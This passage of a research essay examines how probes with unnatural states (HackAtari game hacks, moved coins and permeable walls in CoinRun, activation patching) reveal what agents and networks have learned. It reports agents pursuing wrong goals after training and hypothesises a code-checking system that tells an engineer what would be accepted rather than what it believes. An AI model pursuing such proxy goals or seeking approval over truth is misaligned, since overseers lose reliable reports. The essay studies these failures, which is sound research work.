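The HackAtari software makes tests like these possible for many games. The source code for the standard collection of Atari games isn't openly available, so a tester can't change the rules in the code. Instead, HackAtari overwrites cells in the game's memory while the game is running, and the game then draws the altered state itself.

Pong stores the height of the opponent's paddle in two memory cells, 21 and 50. Changing cell 21 moves the paddle. Changing cell 50 has no effect, and the game replaces the new value at the next step. To freeze the opponent, HackAtari compares the ball's position with its position one step earlier. If the ball is heading towards the agent, HackAtari keeps writing to memory the height at which the opponent last touched the ball.

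*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Delfosse and Blüml, 2025) used the software to compare agents with people on altered versions of 15 games. Most of the alterations simplified the game, and others, such as changes of colour, should not have affected its difficulty. The agents were trained with six algorithms, only on the original games and usually for 200 million frames. Each then played 30 rounds of every version.

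The human players served as the control for difficulty, playing several rounds of the original and altered games. To limit the effect of a lucky round or a lapse of attention, the researchers averaged the middle half of each person's scores and gave every person equal weight. The argument is that if people do at least as well on the altered game, greater difficulty can't explain the agents' lower scores, so the agents must have learned a shortcut. *JAXtari* (2026), a later paper on similar software, summarises the outcome by saying that agents can fail even on variations that people find easier.

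According to the scores in the study's appendix, agents trained with DQN lost more than half their score in 13 of the 15 games, those trained with PPO in 11, and those trained with IMPALA in nine.

In Pong, five of the six algorithms did very badly against the frozen opponent. The table's last column shows how much each agent's lead over random play changed, calculated with the random scores from the 2024 papers.

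| Algorithm | Ordinary Pong | Frozen opponent | Change in lead over random play |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 | −87% |
| Munchausen DQN | 20 | −16 | −90% |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 | −95% |
| C51 | 5 | −13 | −72% |
| PPO | 18 | −15 | −87% |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 | −12% |

The IMPALA agents were the exception, losing almost nothing when the paddle was frozen, so a frozen paddle doesn't disrupt every pixel network. They had also trained on a game in which the ball and the opponent's paddle moved together, so the frozen paddle was presumably just as new to them. Perhaps they had learned to follow the ball or were harder to confuse. The type of image-processing network probably isn't the reason, because the PPO agents used the same type. The algorithm may not be the reason either, because another team had trained the IMPALA agents, and Delfosse and Blüml had to run them with different software.

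The Pong results make it likely that many pixel agents use the opponent's paddle to decide where to go. The paddle is an almost perfect cue in training, a readable agent learned to use it, and most other agents fail when it is misleading. Measuring where those agents moved would strengthen the case far more than collecting more scores.

### Easier for whom?

Human scores are a doubtful control for how hard a game is for a network. The HackAtari paper includes a small pilot in which at least three people played each game. In Kangaroo, the player climbs past monkeys and falling coconuts to rescue a baby kangaroo. When Delfosse and colleagues removed these dangers, people's average score rose from 2,344 to 12,200, while the PPO agents' score fell from 1,838 to zero. PPO agents trained from the start on the safe version also scored zero. Agents in the original game tend to collect points by punching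 monkeys, and those trained without monkeys never came across a reward to learn from. People found the safe version easier because they could see that they should climb.

In the pilot, people lost by an average of 13.7 points on ordinary Pong and 12.2 against the frozen opponent, but their scores varied too much for that difference to show that freezing the opponent made the game easier for them. A more useful control is a network trained against the frozen opponent from the start. PPO agents trained that way scored 18.1, compared with 16.0 for agents trained and tested on ordinary Pong, so the frozen game is no harder for this kind of agent.

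Neither control shows that the altered state is familiar to the agent under test. A person looking at a stationary paddle or a stopped car can draw on a lifetime of seeing stationary things, but the agent has seen only the training game. The retrained network has had millions of frames to get used to the change.

In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a busy road. Delfosse and Blüml's PPO agents scored 31 on the original game but about 8 when all the cars stood still, even though crossing should then be trivial. The same agents scored 39 when the cars stopped at the edge. IMPALA showed the opposite pattern, with 35 when the cars stood still and 11 when they stopped at the edge. Stopping the cars is an ambiguous intervention for these agents because the result depends on where the cars stop, although a person would probably find both versions easy.

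The drop may have occurred because some agents had learned to wait for a nearby car to pass. This rule is sensible in traffic and relies on the right cue, but an agent following it will wait forever if the car never moves. A drop on a game that people find easier can therefore come from a good rule that doesn't cover the new case.

### Colours and coordinates

Colour changes separate difficulty from familiarity more clearly. When Delfosse and Blüml turned the player's boxer red in Boxing, the match became no harder, but the scores of all six kinds of pixel agent fell from between 77 and 99 points to slightly below zero. However, the PPO agents receive the screen in greyscale, so a red boxer on a green background may be hard for them to make out, though it is obvious to a person. If so, we can infer very little about the picture the network receives from how easily people play the recoloured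 game.

These agents rely on the boxer's original shade in the sense that the function they compute depends on it. This does not show that they were pursuing the wrong goal, because they may have been trying to land punches but unable to find their own boxer.

The next table tests this explanation by comparing PPO agents with different inputs, including some that receive objects instead of pixels. Masks show every object as a plain block, and the list of objects gives each one's type and position. In one version of Boxing, the two boxers swap starting positions.

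| Input | Boxing | Boxing, player red | Boxing, positions swapped | Breakout | Breakout, paddle and ball red |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 99 | −1 | 57 | 391 | 4 |
| Masks | 96 | 96 | −65 | 259 | 256 |
| List of objects | 87 | 87 | −35 | 38 | 38 |
| SCoBot | 51 | 51 | 63 | 21 | 21 |

Recolouring made almost no difference to the agents that received objects, as expected, since their inputs leave out colour. This confirms that the pixel agents collapsed because the screen looked different, not because the game was harder. In Pong, a SCoBot failed when the opponent was hidden even though it never sees the screen, which suggests that visual strangeness isn't the whole explanation there.

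Swapping the boxers had the opposite effect. The object list identified each boxer, but the score of the agent using it still fell from 87 to −35, much further than the pixel agent's. So removing the pixels doesn't make every state familiar. An agent that has always fought from one side may have learned nothing about fighting from the other.

If the masks make both boxers look like plain blocks, the agent may also recognise its own boxer by where it starts. Swapping the positions would then make it steer as if it were the opponent. The agent would really be relying on a misleading cue, but we couldn't tell this from unfamiliarity with the other side by the score alone.

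Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, tested how much it matters how an agent receives positions. Usually, each object's position is measured from a corner of the screen. If the player is at column 4 and a target is at column 9 of the same row, the network gets different numbers than if they are at columns 0 and 5, although the correct move is the same. They subtracted the player's position and velocity from those of every object, so that the target's position was "five to the right" in both cases. They did not change the network's design.

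Agents trained on 13 original Atari games were then tested on HackAtari's variations. Those with ordinary coordinates lost 30% of their score, while those with relative coordinates lost only 4%. Both had trained on the same games, with the same cues occurring together, so much of the 30% drop must have come from how the network received its input rather than from misleading cues.

These figures are averages over many variations, and most of the Pong agents did far worse than that. Derstroff and colleagues measure the share of performance retained as (altered score − lowest possible score) / (original score − lowest possible score). The PPO agents in the 2025 study fell from 18 to −15 against the frozen opponent, so they retained 15% by this measure.

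Relative coordinates also don't prevent an agent from choosing the wrong cue. The rule in the SCoBot's decision tree used the vertical distance between the agent's paddle and the opponent's, which is a relative position. In ordinary Pong, an agent can get nearly to the right place for the ball by keeping that distance small.

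## CoinRun: moving the coin and opening the wall

A low score, such as the Pong agents' against a frozen opponent, shows that an agent failed but not what it was doing instead. In the platform game CoinRun, researchers could see where the agent went. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) used the game to provide one of the first experimental examples of *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

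The other way to fail in new conditions is to break down. Langosco and colleagues illustrate this in slides about the work by changing the contrast of CoinRun's picture. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) turned another agent's view upside down, and the agent got stuck near the top of the map.

### Moving the coin

The CoinRun agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is the only source of reward. Langosco and colleagues trained it on 100,000 computer-generated levels with varied layouts. The coin was always at the right end, next to a wall, and touching it ended the level. "Go to the coin" and "go right" therefore earned the same reward.

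The test levels had the coin in random places that the agent could get to. These levels are unreached but possible, and the game renders them normally. The agent still handled the obstacles competently, but it generally went past the coin to the right-hand end of the level.

An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it fairly often, because the coin may lie in its path. Langosco and colleagues therefore estimated how often a policy would miss an invisible coin. Their agents reached the end without the coin less often than this estimate. The coin may have attracted them a little, or some may have died before reaching the end, which also lowers the rate.

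Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. A commenter on an earlier account of the work, *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), read the chart as showing that failures fell to about a third. So this kind of network can learn to go for a coin in the middle of a level, and such levels aren't too strange or difficult for it. But the agents that learned this are different policies from the one under test.

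The 2% figure doesn't carry over to other games. Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of "distinguishing" training levels, where pursuing the wrong goal can reduce the agent's reward. In two of their three maze games, ordinary training produced agents with the wrong goal until that share reached about 10%. In the third, 1% was enough to prevent this. They also tested training methods that replay the levels on which the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. These methods needed only 1% in the game with cheese in the corner. But in a game with keys and chests, one of them did worse than ordinary training because it estimated the best possible score poorly.

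Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) later measured how often a standard agent picks up the moved coin in *CoinRun*. The agent picked it up in 59.13% of 50,000 levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline policy that switched at random between moving right, right and up, and right and down. With so many levels, chance would rarely shift the agent's figure by more than half a percentage point, so the gap is probably real. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that the trained agent did better because it had learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck.

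"Ignores the coin" can therefore mean that the agent would take much the same route if the coin weren't there, but not that it usually misses the coin. The random baseline is a poor test of this because it differs from the agent in skill as well as in how it responds to the coin. A better test would run the same agent through the same levels with and without a visible coin and compare its paths. Armstrong and colleagues show one telling case, in which the agent jumps against the right-hand wall forever with the coin in view behind it.

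A network that "ignores the coin" may still register it. jbkjr and Langosco looked inside a CoinRun network and found several internal features that responded to scenes with coins, though none seemed to detect a coin regardless of its surroundings. An agent like this might go past a coin because it doesn't recognise one away from the wall. Jacob Hilton, who had worked on the interpretability tools they used, pointed out that the network came from an older version of CoinRun that looked slightly different, so the test levels were stranger to it than the researchers had realised.

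### A wall the agent can walk through

Moving the coin shows that the agent isn't heading for the coin. It might instead be going right, or going to the wall at the end of the level. Ordinary levels can't distinguish these two because the end wall is always on the right and always solid, so an agent that goes right as far as it can also ends up at the wall.

The two descriptions differ only in what the agent would do if it could get past the wall. So Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, which the rules of the game don't allow. An agent heading for the wall should stop there, or come back after passing through. The agent reached the wall in 114 cases, and each time it went through and kept moving right.

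As with the impossible inputs in the example of the light and the front car, the impossible state is useful here because it is the only place where the two rules differ. It also does little to confuse the agent at first. If the wall looks the same as usual, the agent sees a familiar picture when it decides to keep pressing right, and the tester has changed only the result of that decision.

The agent's behavior beyond the wall is weaker evidence. In training, every successful level ended at the coin beside the wall, so the agent never had a reason to stop there or turn back. An agent that was heading for the wall might overshoot and then be unable to return. To rule this out, a tester could start the agent to the right of a wall and see whether it can go left to reach something it does pursue. Without such a test, "go right" is the simplest description that fits the behavior, but "go to the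 wall" may fit too.

By contrast, the agent's critic, which estimates future reward, gave its highest estimate when the agent was just to the left of the wall, where the coin had been in training. In a separate test on 950 images, its estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no clear difference. Langosco and colleagues conclude that the critic and the part that chooses actions had learned different wrong goals.

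The critic and the policy can differ because the critic helps to train the policy but doesn't choose its actions afterwards. The critic's high estimate beside the wall is a prediction of reward, and in training that prediction was correct. Its lower estimates beyond the wall may be artefacts, because it was never trained on states with the agent there. The test is therefore better evidence about what the agent does than about what the critic "values". It also shows that a tester who inspected only the critic would have predicted the agent's behaviour wrongly.

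Later summaries often don't make these distinctions. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) says that the agent learned to go to the end of the level, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that it went to the coin's original location. Both are fair descriptions of the test with the moved coin, but the agent went past the coin's original location whenever it could get through the wall.

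### Testing for competence

Langosco and colleagues propose a formal competence check, based on earlier work by Orseau and colleagues. It compares two explanations of the path τ that an agent takes:

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | goal R) × prior(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | fixed rule d) × prior(d)

The first is the probability of the path if the agent is seeking some goal, averaged over possible goals. The second is the path's probability if the agent is a "device" that follows a fixed rule, averaged over possible rules. A failure counts as goal misgeneralization if the agent earns little reward and the first probability is higher on average than the second.

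They tried this on a 20-by-20 grid, where the possible goals were the squares the agent could reach. A device could detect only whether the square in front of it was empty, a wall, the start or the goal. Both kinds of agent sometimes moved at random. In the table, a lower −log p means a better fit.

| Path | −log p, goal-seeker | −log p, device | Probability of goal-seeker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the goal in its training position | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
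| Goes to the old position after the goal moves | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Wanders after the start moves | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goes to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

For the path to the old position, the goal-seeking explanation fits millions of times better than the device. For the wandering path, the device is about 14 times as likely. The check therefore separates a wrong goal from a breakdown, but these were easy cases. The researchers scripted both paths, and the moves on the wandering one were random unless it crossed a memorised route.

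Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments and that it is hard to choose a sensible range of possible goals. For CoinRun, they relied on watching the agent get past obstacles. The formal check might not have given the answer they wanted, because "move right and jump over things" is a simple fixed rule, and the check could classify an agent that follows it as a device.

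Their first maze experiment is a clearer example of an agent pursuing a goal. They trained a mouse to reach cheese that was always in the top right corner, and it kept going to that corner when they put the cheese elsewhere. Each maze needed a different series of turns, so the mouse couldn't have got there by always moving in one direction.

Shah and colleagues use a looser definition. A policy's behaviour is consistent with a goal if it performs well at the corresponding task, whether or not it represents the goal internally. They also require the policy to be capable of the *intended* goal, meaning that a little extra training would enable it to do well. Armstrong and colleagues provide some evidence of this for CoinRun. Their own system inferred two possible rewards from unlabelled test levels, and a person chose the right one. After 100,000 further training steps, compared with 200 million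 for the standard agent, it picked up the coin in 71.70% of levels.

Neither definition identifies a unique goal. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, ask whether a mouse that runs to some cheese wants that piece, any cheese or just to stop being hungry. They conclude that researchers can't measure goal-directedness objectively, only how well a formal model fits a system. They are right about the check above, because its result depends on which goals and devices the researchers include. But some of these disagreements can be tested. Opening the wall distinguished "go right" from "go to the wall", which had looked like the same goal.

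### The yellow line and the yellow gem

In another maze, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, leaving out mazes where it had to cross the red line to get to the gem. The agent usually moved capably, so the result doesn't look like a breakdown.

On one reading, the test revealed that the agent had learned to seek yellow things. The network's weights were fixed before anyone put a gem in the maze, and they determined how likely the agent was to go each way. Langosco and colleagues also saw consistent behaviour across several training runs.

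The other reading is that nothing in the agent's reward favoured colour over shape, because it had seen only yellow lines in training. On this view, the test forced a choice that the agent had no established way to make, so it is misleading to describe the result as an aim the agent had all along.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents. They first noticed a flaw in the original test. The software shrinks the picture to 64 by 64 pixels before the agent receives it, which made lines invisible about half of the time and gems only about a fifth of the time. An agent with no preference would then choose the gem about 65% of the time, assuming that the two objects disappear independently and that the agent goes to the visible object if only one is visible and otherwise picks at random. The flaw could therefore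 explain much of the apparent preference, though probably not all of it.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek built a simpler maze in which both objects were always visible. They trained 100 agents, changing only the random seed, which determines the network's starting weights and its training levels. Most still preferred the yellow gem to the red line, but several had no preference. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents chose the line and others chose the gem. Most of these agents were still competent. Trained agents generally took about four steps to reach an object, compared with 96 for random movement.

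This seems to happen because a screen makes yellow from red and green light, and the network receives the red, green and blue values separately. An agent can therefore find a yellow line by looking only for green. It will then go to a yellow gem instead of a red line, even though it hasn't learned anything about yellow itself. On a plain black background, agents split roughly evenly between a red line and a green line. How strongly an agent preferred green to red accounted for 56% of the variation in its preference for the gem over the red line.

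The first reading is right about the finished agent, which has a definite tendency, and the second is right about the training method, which didn't determine which colour values an agent would use. But the original test doesn't establish that the agent "seeks yellow things" or "prefers colour to shape", and either description would mislead someone who wanted to know what it does with a green line. The test shows only that this agent usually goes to a yellow gem when the alternative is a red line.

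A competence check can't settle this, because an agent that walks straight to either object would pass. Testers need more pairs of objects, and more than one agent to draw conclusions about a training method. Among 512 agents that Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained to reach a white line, only one was highly capable and also strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.

### Whether an aim extends beyond training

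An agent's choice may be predictable even when reward doesn't determine it. Brown and Young found that their agents had orderly preferences between objects they had never seen together, and also tried to predict those preferences from the agents' training history. Their model gives each object a score v based on its colour and shape. When that object is the only one in the maze, the agent reaches it with probability e^v/(1 + e^v). Training on a goal raises the weights of its colour and shape features until the goal's score is high enough, and some features gain weight faster than others.

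This explains why the order of training can matter. Suppose an agent first learns to reach a red cross and then a red ring. The ring's score is already fairly high because it is red, so the agent has less to gain from learning to value its shape. Brown and Young found that a familiar feature does strengthen in this way and limits how much the agent learns to value a new one. Their model, which had 57 fitted parameters shared across 298 agents, predicted preferences better than the alternatives they tried. It also worked on agents trained in two stages when fitted only to agents trained in one.

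These results make it more reasonable to say that an agent has an aim outside training, at least when one short description predicts many of its choices. But Brown and Young trained each agent with a single random seed, so they didn't measure how much a preference would change if they repeated the training. In the yellow-line maze, repeating the training sometimes changed the preference a great deal.

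Knowing an agent's aim may still not be enough to predict its behaviour. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) consider a medical AI that chooses between treatments A and B to get the best average outcome. It has learned exactly what each treatment does to its usual patients, whose blood pressure varies. Some new patients also take a second drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. The researchers construct two internal models that agree about the usual patients. For the new patients, the first model implies average outcomes of 0.2 for A and 0.8 for B, while the second implies 0.8 for A and 0.4 for B. An observer who has seen only the usual patients can't tell which treatment the AI will choose for the new ones.

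They also prove when an observer can rule out a choice. Roughly, this is easier if the condition the tester imposes was already common in training. The result of a probe that produces a very unusual state was therefore hard to predict from earlier behaviour, which makes it informative but risky to generalise from.

An agent with the right goal can also go to the wrong place because it is mistaken about its surroundings. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) therefore judges an agent's actions against its internal beliefs as well as the facts. For CoinRun, that would mean checking whether the network recognizes the moved coin as a coin before concluding that the coin isn't the agent's goal.

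Friedl and colleagues extend the problem to systems that answer questions. Suppose developers train a system to judge whether computer code is correct, and a human engineer marks its answers. If the engineer never makes a mistake in training, "give the answer you believe" and "give the answer the engineer would accept" earn the same reward, like going to the coin and going right. Their proof about ambiguous goals applies here too, so training that favours neither could produce a system that gives the answer the engineer would accept. The two goals lead to different answers only on code that would fool the engineer. A tester can create such a case by planting a subtle bug, but only if somebody other than the engineer knows about it.

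## Changing a network's internal activations

An agent's path through a CoinRun level doesn't reveal whether its network detected the coin. Researchers can look for activations that respond to coins, but the network may not use them. To find out which activations it uses, they can change them while the network runs.

A neural network processes its input in layers. Each layer turns one list of numbers into another, and these numbers are the network's *activations*. In *activation patching*, a tester copies some activations from one run into another. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain the method with a language model that knows where landmarks are:

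1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and store the activations of one component, such as a layer.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", but overwrite that component's activations with the stored ones.
3. Compare the output with the usual one. If the model now continues with "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component probably matters for recalling the location.

Both sentences are ordinary text, but in the second run, one component holds activations from the Eiffel Tower sentence while others hold activations from the Colosseum sentence. Perhaps no input would produce that combination, in which case the test has put the network in an impossible state.

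### Mixing two natural states

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* that patching can easily create such states. Suppose a layer has only two activations, and the states that ordinary inputs produce fill a circle of radius r. One of these natural states lies r to the right of the centre, and another lies r above the centre. Combining the first state's horizontal coordinate with the second's vertical coordinate gives a point at distance √(r² + r²) = r√2 from the centre, about 41% further out than the outermost natural states.

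Many other mixtures stay inside the circle. But Grant and colleagues show that if natural states fill a region without holes or dents, every mixture stays inside only if the region is a box with sides parallel to the axes. In such a box, the value of one coordinate doesn't limit the others. The commuter's light and car limit each other, so mixing (0,0) with (1,1) gives the impossible (1,0).

Grant and colleagues also measured three common methods in language models:

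- *Mean-difference patching* adds the average difference between two kinds of input to the activations.
- A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that breaks activations down into a few features and rebuilds them, and the rebuilt activations replace the originals.
- *Distributed alignment search* uses training to find a direction among the activations that seems to carry some variable, then patches only along that direction.

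Grant and colleagues compared the natural and altered states using the earth mover's distance, which is roughly how far the points in one set must move, on average, to match the other. For all three methods, this distance was greater than that between two sets of natural states. They point out that this doesn't make the methods' conclusions wrong.

### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Grant and colleagues call a difference from natural states *harmless* if it doesn't affect later layers. If the next layer multiplies the activations h by a weight matrix W, adding a change v for which Wv = 0 doesn't alter the layer's output, because W(h + v) = Wh. Later layers may also use only the sign of some activation, so changing it from 3 to 1 has no effect, even if 1 never naturally occurs with the other activations' values.

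Divergence is *pernicious* if it wakes a pathway that natural states leave inactive, or if it changes behaviour in situations the tester didn't try. Grant and colleagues built a small network to illustrate both. It receives four activations and computes three units:

u₁ = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

u₂ = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)

u₃ = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network answers A if the units add up to more than 0, and B otherwise. Each class has two natural states. The average A state minus the average B state is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and the tester adds this vector to each B state.

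| State | h₁ to h₄ | u₁, u₂, u₃ | Sum | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 | A |
| Second A | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 | A |
| First B | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | B |
| Second B | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | B |
| First B, patched | 0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 0, 0.5 | 0.5 | A |
| Second B, patched | 0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5 | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 | A |

The patch changes both answers to A, so a tester who looked only at the answers might conclude that the patch had isolated how the network recognises A. This is partly right for the second B state, where the patch activates u₁, as a natural A state does. But for the first B state, the patch works entirely through u₃, which is 0 in all four natural states.

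Grant and colleagues suggest moving a patched state to the nearest mixture of natural A states, and report that the effect then disappears. But for both patched states that mixture is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the midpoint of the two A states, and the network outputs B there too. The midpoint isn't a natural state either, so this safeguard can still leave the network in an unnatural state.

To show a hidden change in behaviour, the paper adds a third answer, C, and a number c that represents the context. After the patch to the first B state, the network answers A when c is below 0.75 and C when it is higher. Without a patch, it answers C only when c is above 1.25. (The paper gives this limit as 1, but its weights imply 1.25.) A tester who tried the patch only at c = 0 would not learn that it makes the network answer C at c = 1.

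Whether a divergence is harmful therefore depends on the claim being tested. The claim that adding this vector makes the network answer A is true for both B states at c = 0, whichever unit is responsible, but the claim that the network normally recognises A through the units this patch activates is false for the first B state. Some claims require unnatural states. For example, a tester has to change the activations along a direction to check that later layers ignore it.

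### Keeping patched states close to natural ones

Grant and colleagues' remedy is to add a penalty to distributed alignment search, which normally looks for a direction that produces the right output when patched. The penalty is based on how far the patched state is from a target. If the patch should leave one variable low and another high, the target is the average of natural states with those values. The network's weights stay fixed, so the tester is still studying the original network, unlike the researchers who retrained classifiers on masked images.

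In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty brought the patched states closer to natural ones without making the patches less accurate. In an artificial task with ten classes, training on the penalty alone reduced the earth mover's distance between patched and natural states from 0.032 to 0.007. Patches then produced the intended answer in 99.9% of cases, compared with 99.7% for the usual training. The directions learned from the penalty also worked better on classes outside their training set. Over 30 training runs, the distance during training accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy on those classes.

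Those transfer tests used only simple, artificial data. Grant and colleagues also acknowledge that a smaller distance doesn't guarantee that every hidden pathway stays inactive, and that the penalty removes harmless differences along with harmful ones. If two variables always change together, no natural state has one low and the other high, so there are no states to average into a target. The remedy therefore can't separate two cues like the commuter's light and car.

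Grant and colleagues have no general method for telling which divergences are harmful. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, flags patched activations that are far from their usual range and labels them pernicious if the patch has at least 10% of the effect the tester is trying to explain. This rule can't distinguish a patch that works through a hidden pathway from one that works through the usual pathway. In the example above, it would give both patches the same label if it flagged them both. A better rule would be hard to test because nobody knows which successful patches in a real network work for the right reason, as *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out.

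### A patch through a dormant direction

Makelov and colleagues had already shown how a patch along a single direction can mislead. Their simplest example is a network that copies its input x to its output. Its three hidden units hold (x, 0, x), and the output is 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃. Only the third unit passes x to the output. The first varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and the second could affect the output but is always 0.

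Suppose the tester runs the network on 1, which gives (1, 0, 1), and patches in activations from a run on 5, which gives (5, 0, 5). The patch follows the formula

new activations = old activations + (p₅ − p₁)·v,

where v is a direction of length 1, and p₅ and p₁ measure how far each run's activations extend along it. If v points along the third unit, the result is (1, 0, 5) and the output is 5, as the tester would expect.

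Let v point halfway between the first and second units. The first unit differs by 4 between the runs, and the patch splits this difference across both units, adding 2 to each. The result is (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5. The patch again makes the network behave as if its input were 5, but the third unit is still 1. The patch changes the output through the second unit, which no input activates.

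The states (1, 0, 5) and (3, 2, 1) are unnatural, because every input produces a state of the form (x, 0, x). Both give the same output as the natural state (5, 0, 5), so using them would not invalidate a claim about the output. But (3, 2, 1) would mislead a tester who wanted to know which unit carries the signal.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. When a sentence mentions two people and then repeats one of the names, the model can complete it with the other name. For example, it continues "Mary and John went shopping, and John handed some milk to" with "Mary". Kevin Wang and colleagues had traced how it does this. Some of its attention heads, which move information between words, pass on which of the two names came first. They do this through the *residual stream*, the main channel to which every component adds its output. The MLP in layer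 8, a block of neurons, seemed to play almost no part.

Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search twice, once in the MLP and once in the residual stream, to look for a direction that would make the model choose the wrong name. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name and how often the model then chose the wrong name. A reduction of 100% means that the patch removed the preference on average.

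| What they patched | MLP: preference removed | MLP: wrong name | Residual stream: preference removed | Residual stream: wrong name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything at that location | −8% | 0% | 124% | 55% |
| The learned direction | 47% | 4% | 141% | 75% |
| The learned direction, without the part later components ignore | 14% | 0.2% | 128% | 63% |

In the residual stream, all three patches worked. In the MLP, patching one direction removed nearly half of the preference, but patching the whole block slightly strengthened it. Removing the part of the direction that later components ignore also eliminated most of its effect, as expected if the patch used natural variation in that part to activate a dormant direction. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, which can't encode anything learned about names.

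### Whether it was an illusion

Makelov and colleagues call this effect an "interpretability illusion". *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) rejects the label and treats such effects as facts about how networks arrange information. Ordinary inputs change activations in many directions, including some that have no effect on later computation, so even a good direction will usually have a part with no effect. A test that removes this part may therefore reject a good direction.

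They illustrate the problem with the third unit of the copying network. The part of its direction that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and by their calculation, patching along that part alone gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. But they get 1.8 only because they don't scale this vector to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues' formula requires. With that scaling, the output is 5.

The misleading direction also gives 5 in the corrected test. Only one direction in this network has no ignored part, so removing the ignored part from any direction that affects the output leaves that one. Wu and colleagues are right that the test can't separate good from bad directions here, but both directions pass instead of the good one failing. The MLP in GPT-2 Small has 768 independent directions that affect its output, so the test is more informative there.

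Wu and colleagues also question the experiments. They interpret the 4% rate of changed answers as a failure to find anything in the MLP. The preference measure can exaggerate small effects, since a fall in the right answer's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 counts as roughly halving the preference. In a second experiment, on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may only insert the other fact's answer.

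The last objection is good, but it doesn't apply to the experiment on names, where Makelov and colleagues tested the direction on new names and sentences. They also reply that several components usually contribute to one signal, so three effects of this size would change the answer. Even if the effect is small, the results for the whole block and the random weights make it unlikely that the model normally uses this direction. Makelov and colleagues admit that they can't rule out two real signals in the MLP that usually cancel each other out.

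Much of the disagreement is about what a successful patch shows. Wu and colleagues are right that responding to these directions is a real property of the function the network computes. But Makelov and colleagues show that a direction can pass the patching test without carrying the signal when the network runs normally. This is a particular risk when training has selected the direction for its effect on the output.

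### What single patches can't show

Avoiding strange states altogether would also limit what a tester can learn. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) analyses tests that patch one component at a time. Suppose component A sends a number to component B, which normally holds the same number, and that number is 0 in the original run. If the tester patches A, B recalculates and always matches it, but if the tester patches B, A stays at 0.

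One theory might be that the output is b, and another that it is b + a(b − a). The extra term is 0 whenever a and b match and whenever a is 0, so patching only one component can't distinguish the theories. If both are patched to give a = 1 and b = 0, the output is 0 under the first theory and −1 under the second. As with the models f and g, the theories differ only in states that don't otherwise occur.

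Kadu and colleagues examined 185 runs of three language models. In these runs, single patches could in principle distinguish all the theories in the family they tested, because real activations don't lie exactly on lines. But in 171 of the runs, the mean square of an interaction of this kind was over ten times larger when they patched both components instead of one.

They also tested two attention heads from the circuit that Wang and colleagues traced. Changing the earlier head altered the later head's effect on the output by only 2.62% of its typical size in the median run. The single-patch results for those heads therefore carried over well, but they needed the unusual double patch to learn this. They describe the result as exploratory.

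### Othello-GPT's impossible boards

The best-known use of impossible internal states involves the board game Othello. Two players place black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. The model received only the names of the squares played and learned to predict the next one. Its top prediction was illegal in 0.01% of cases. To check that it hadn't just memorized games, they trained another copy without the games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. That copy's top prediction was illegal in only 0.02% of cases.

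They then trained small networks, called probes, to read the board from the model's activations. The best probes misread 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% for probes on an untrained model. This shows that the activations contain information about the board, but the model might not use it. Li and colleagues therefore edited the board inside the model:

1. Give the model part of a game and choose one square.
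2. Adjust the activations in small steps until the probe reports a different state for that square, such as black instead of white.
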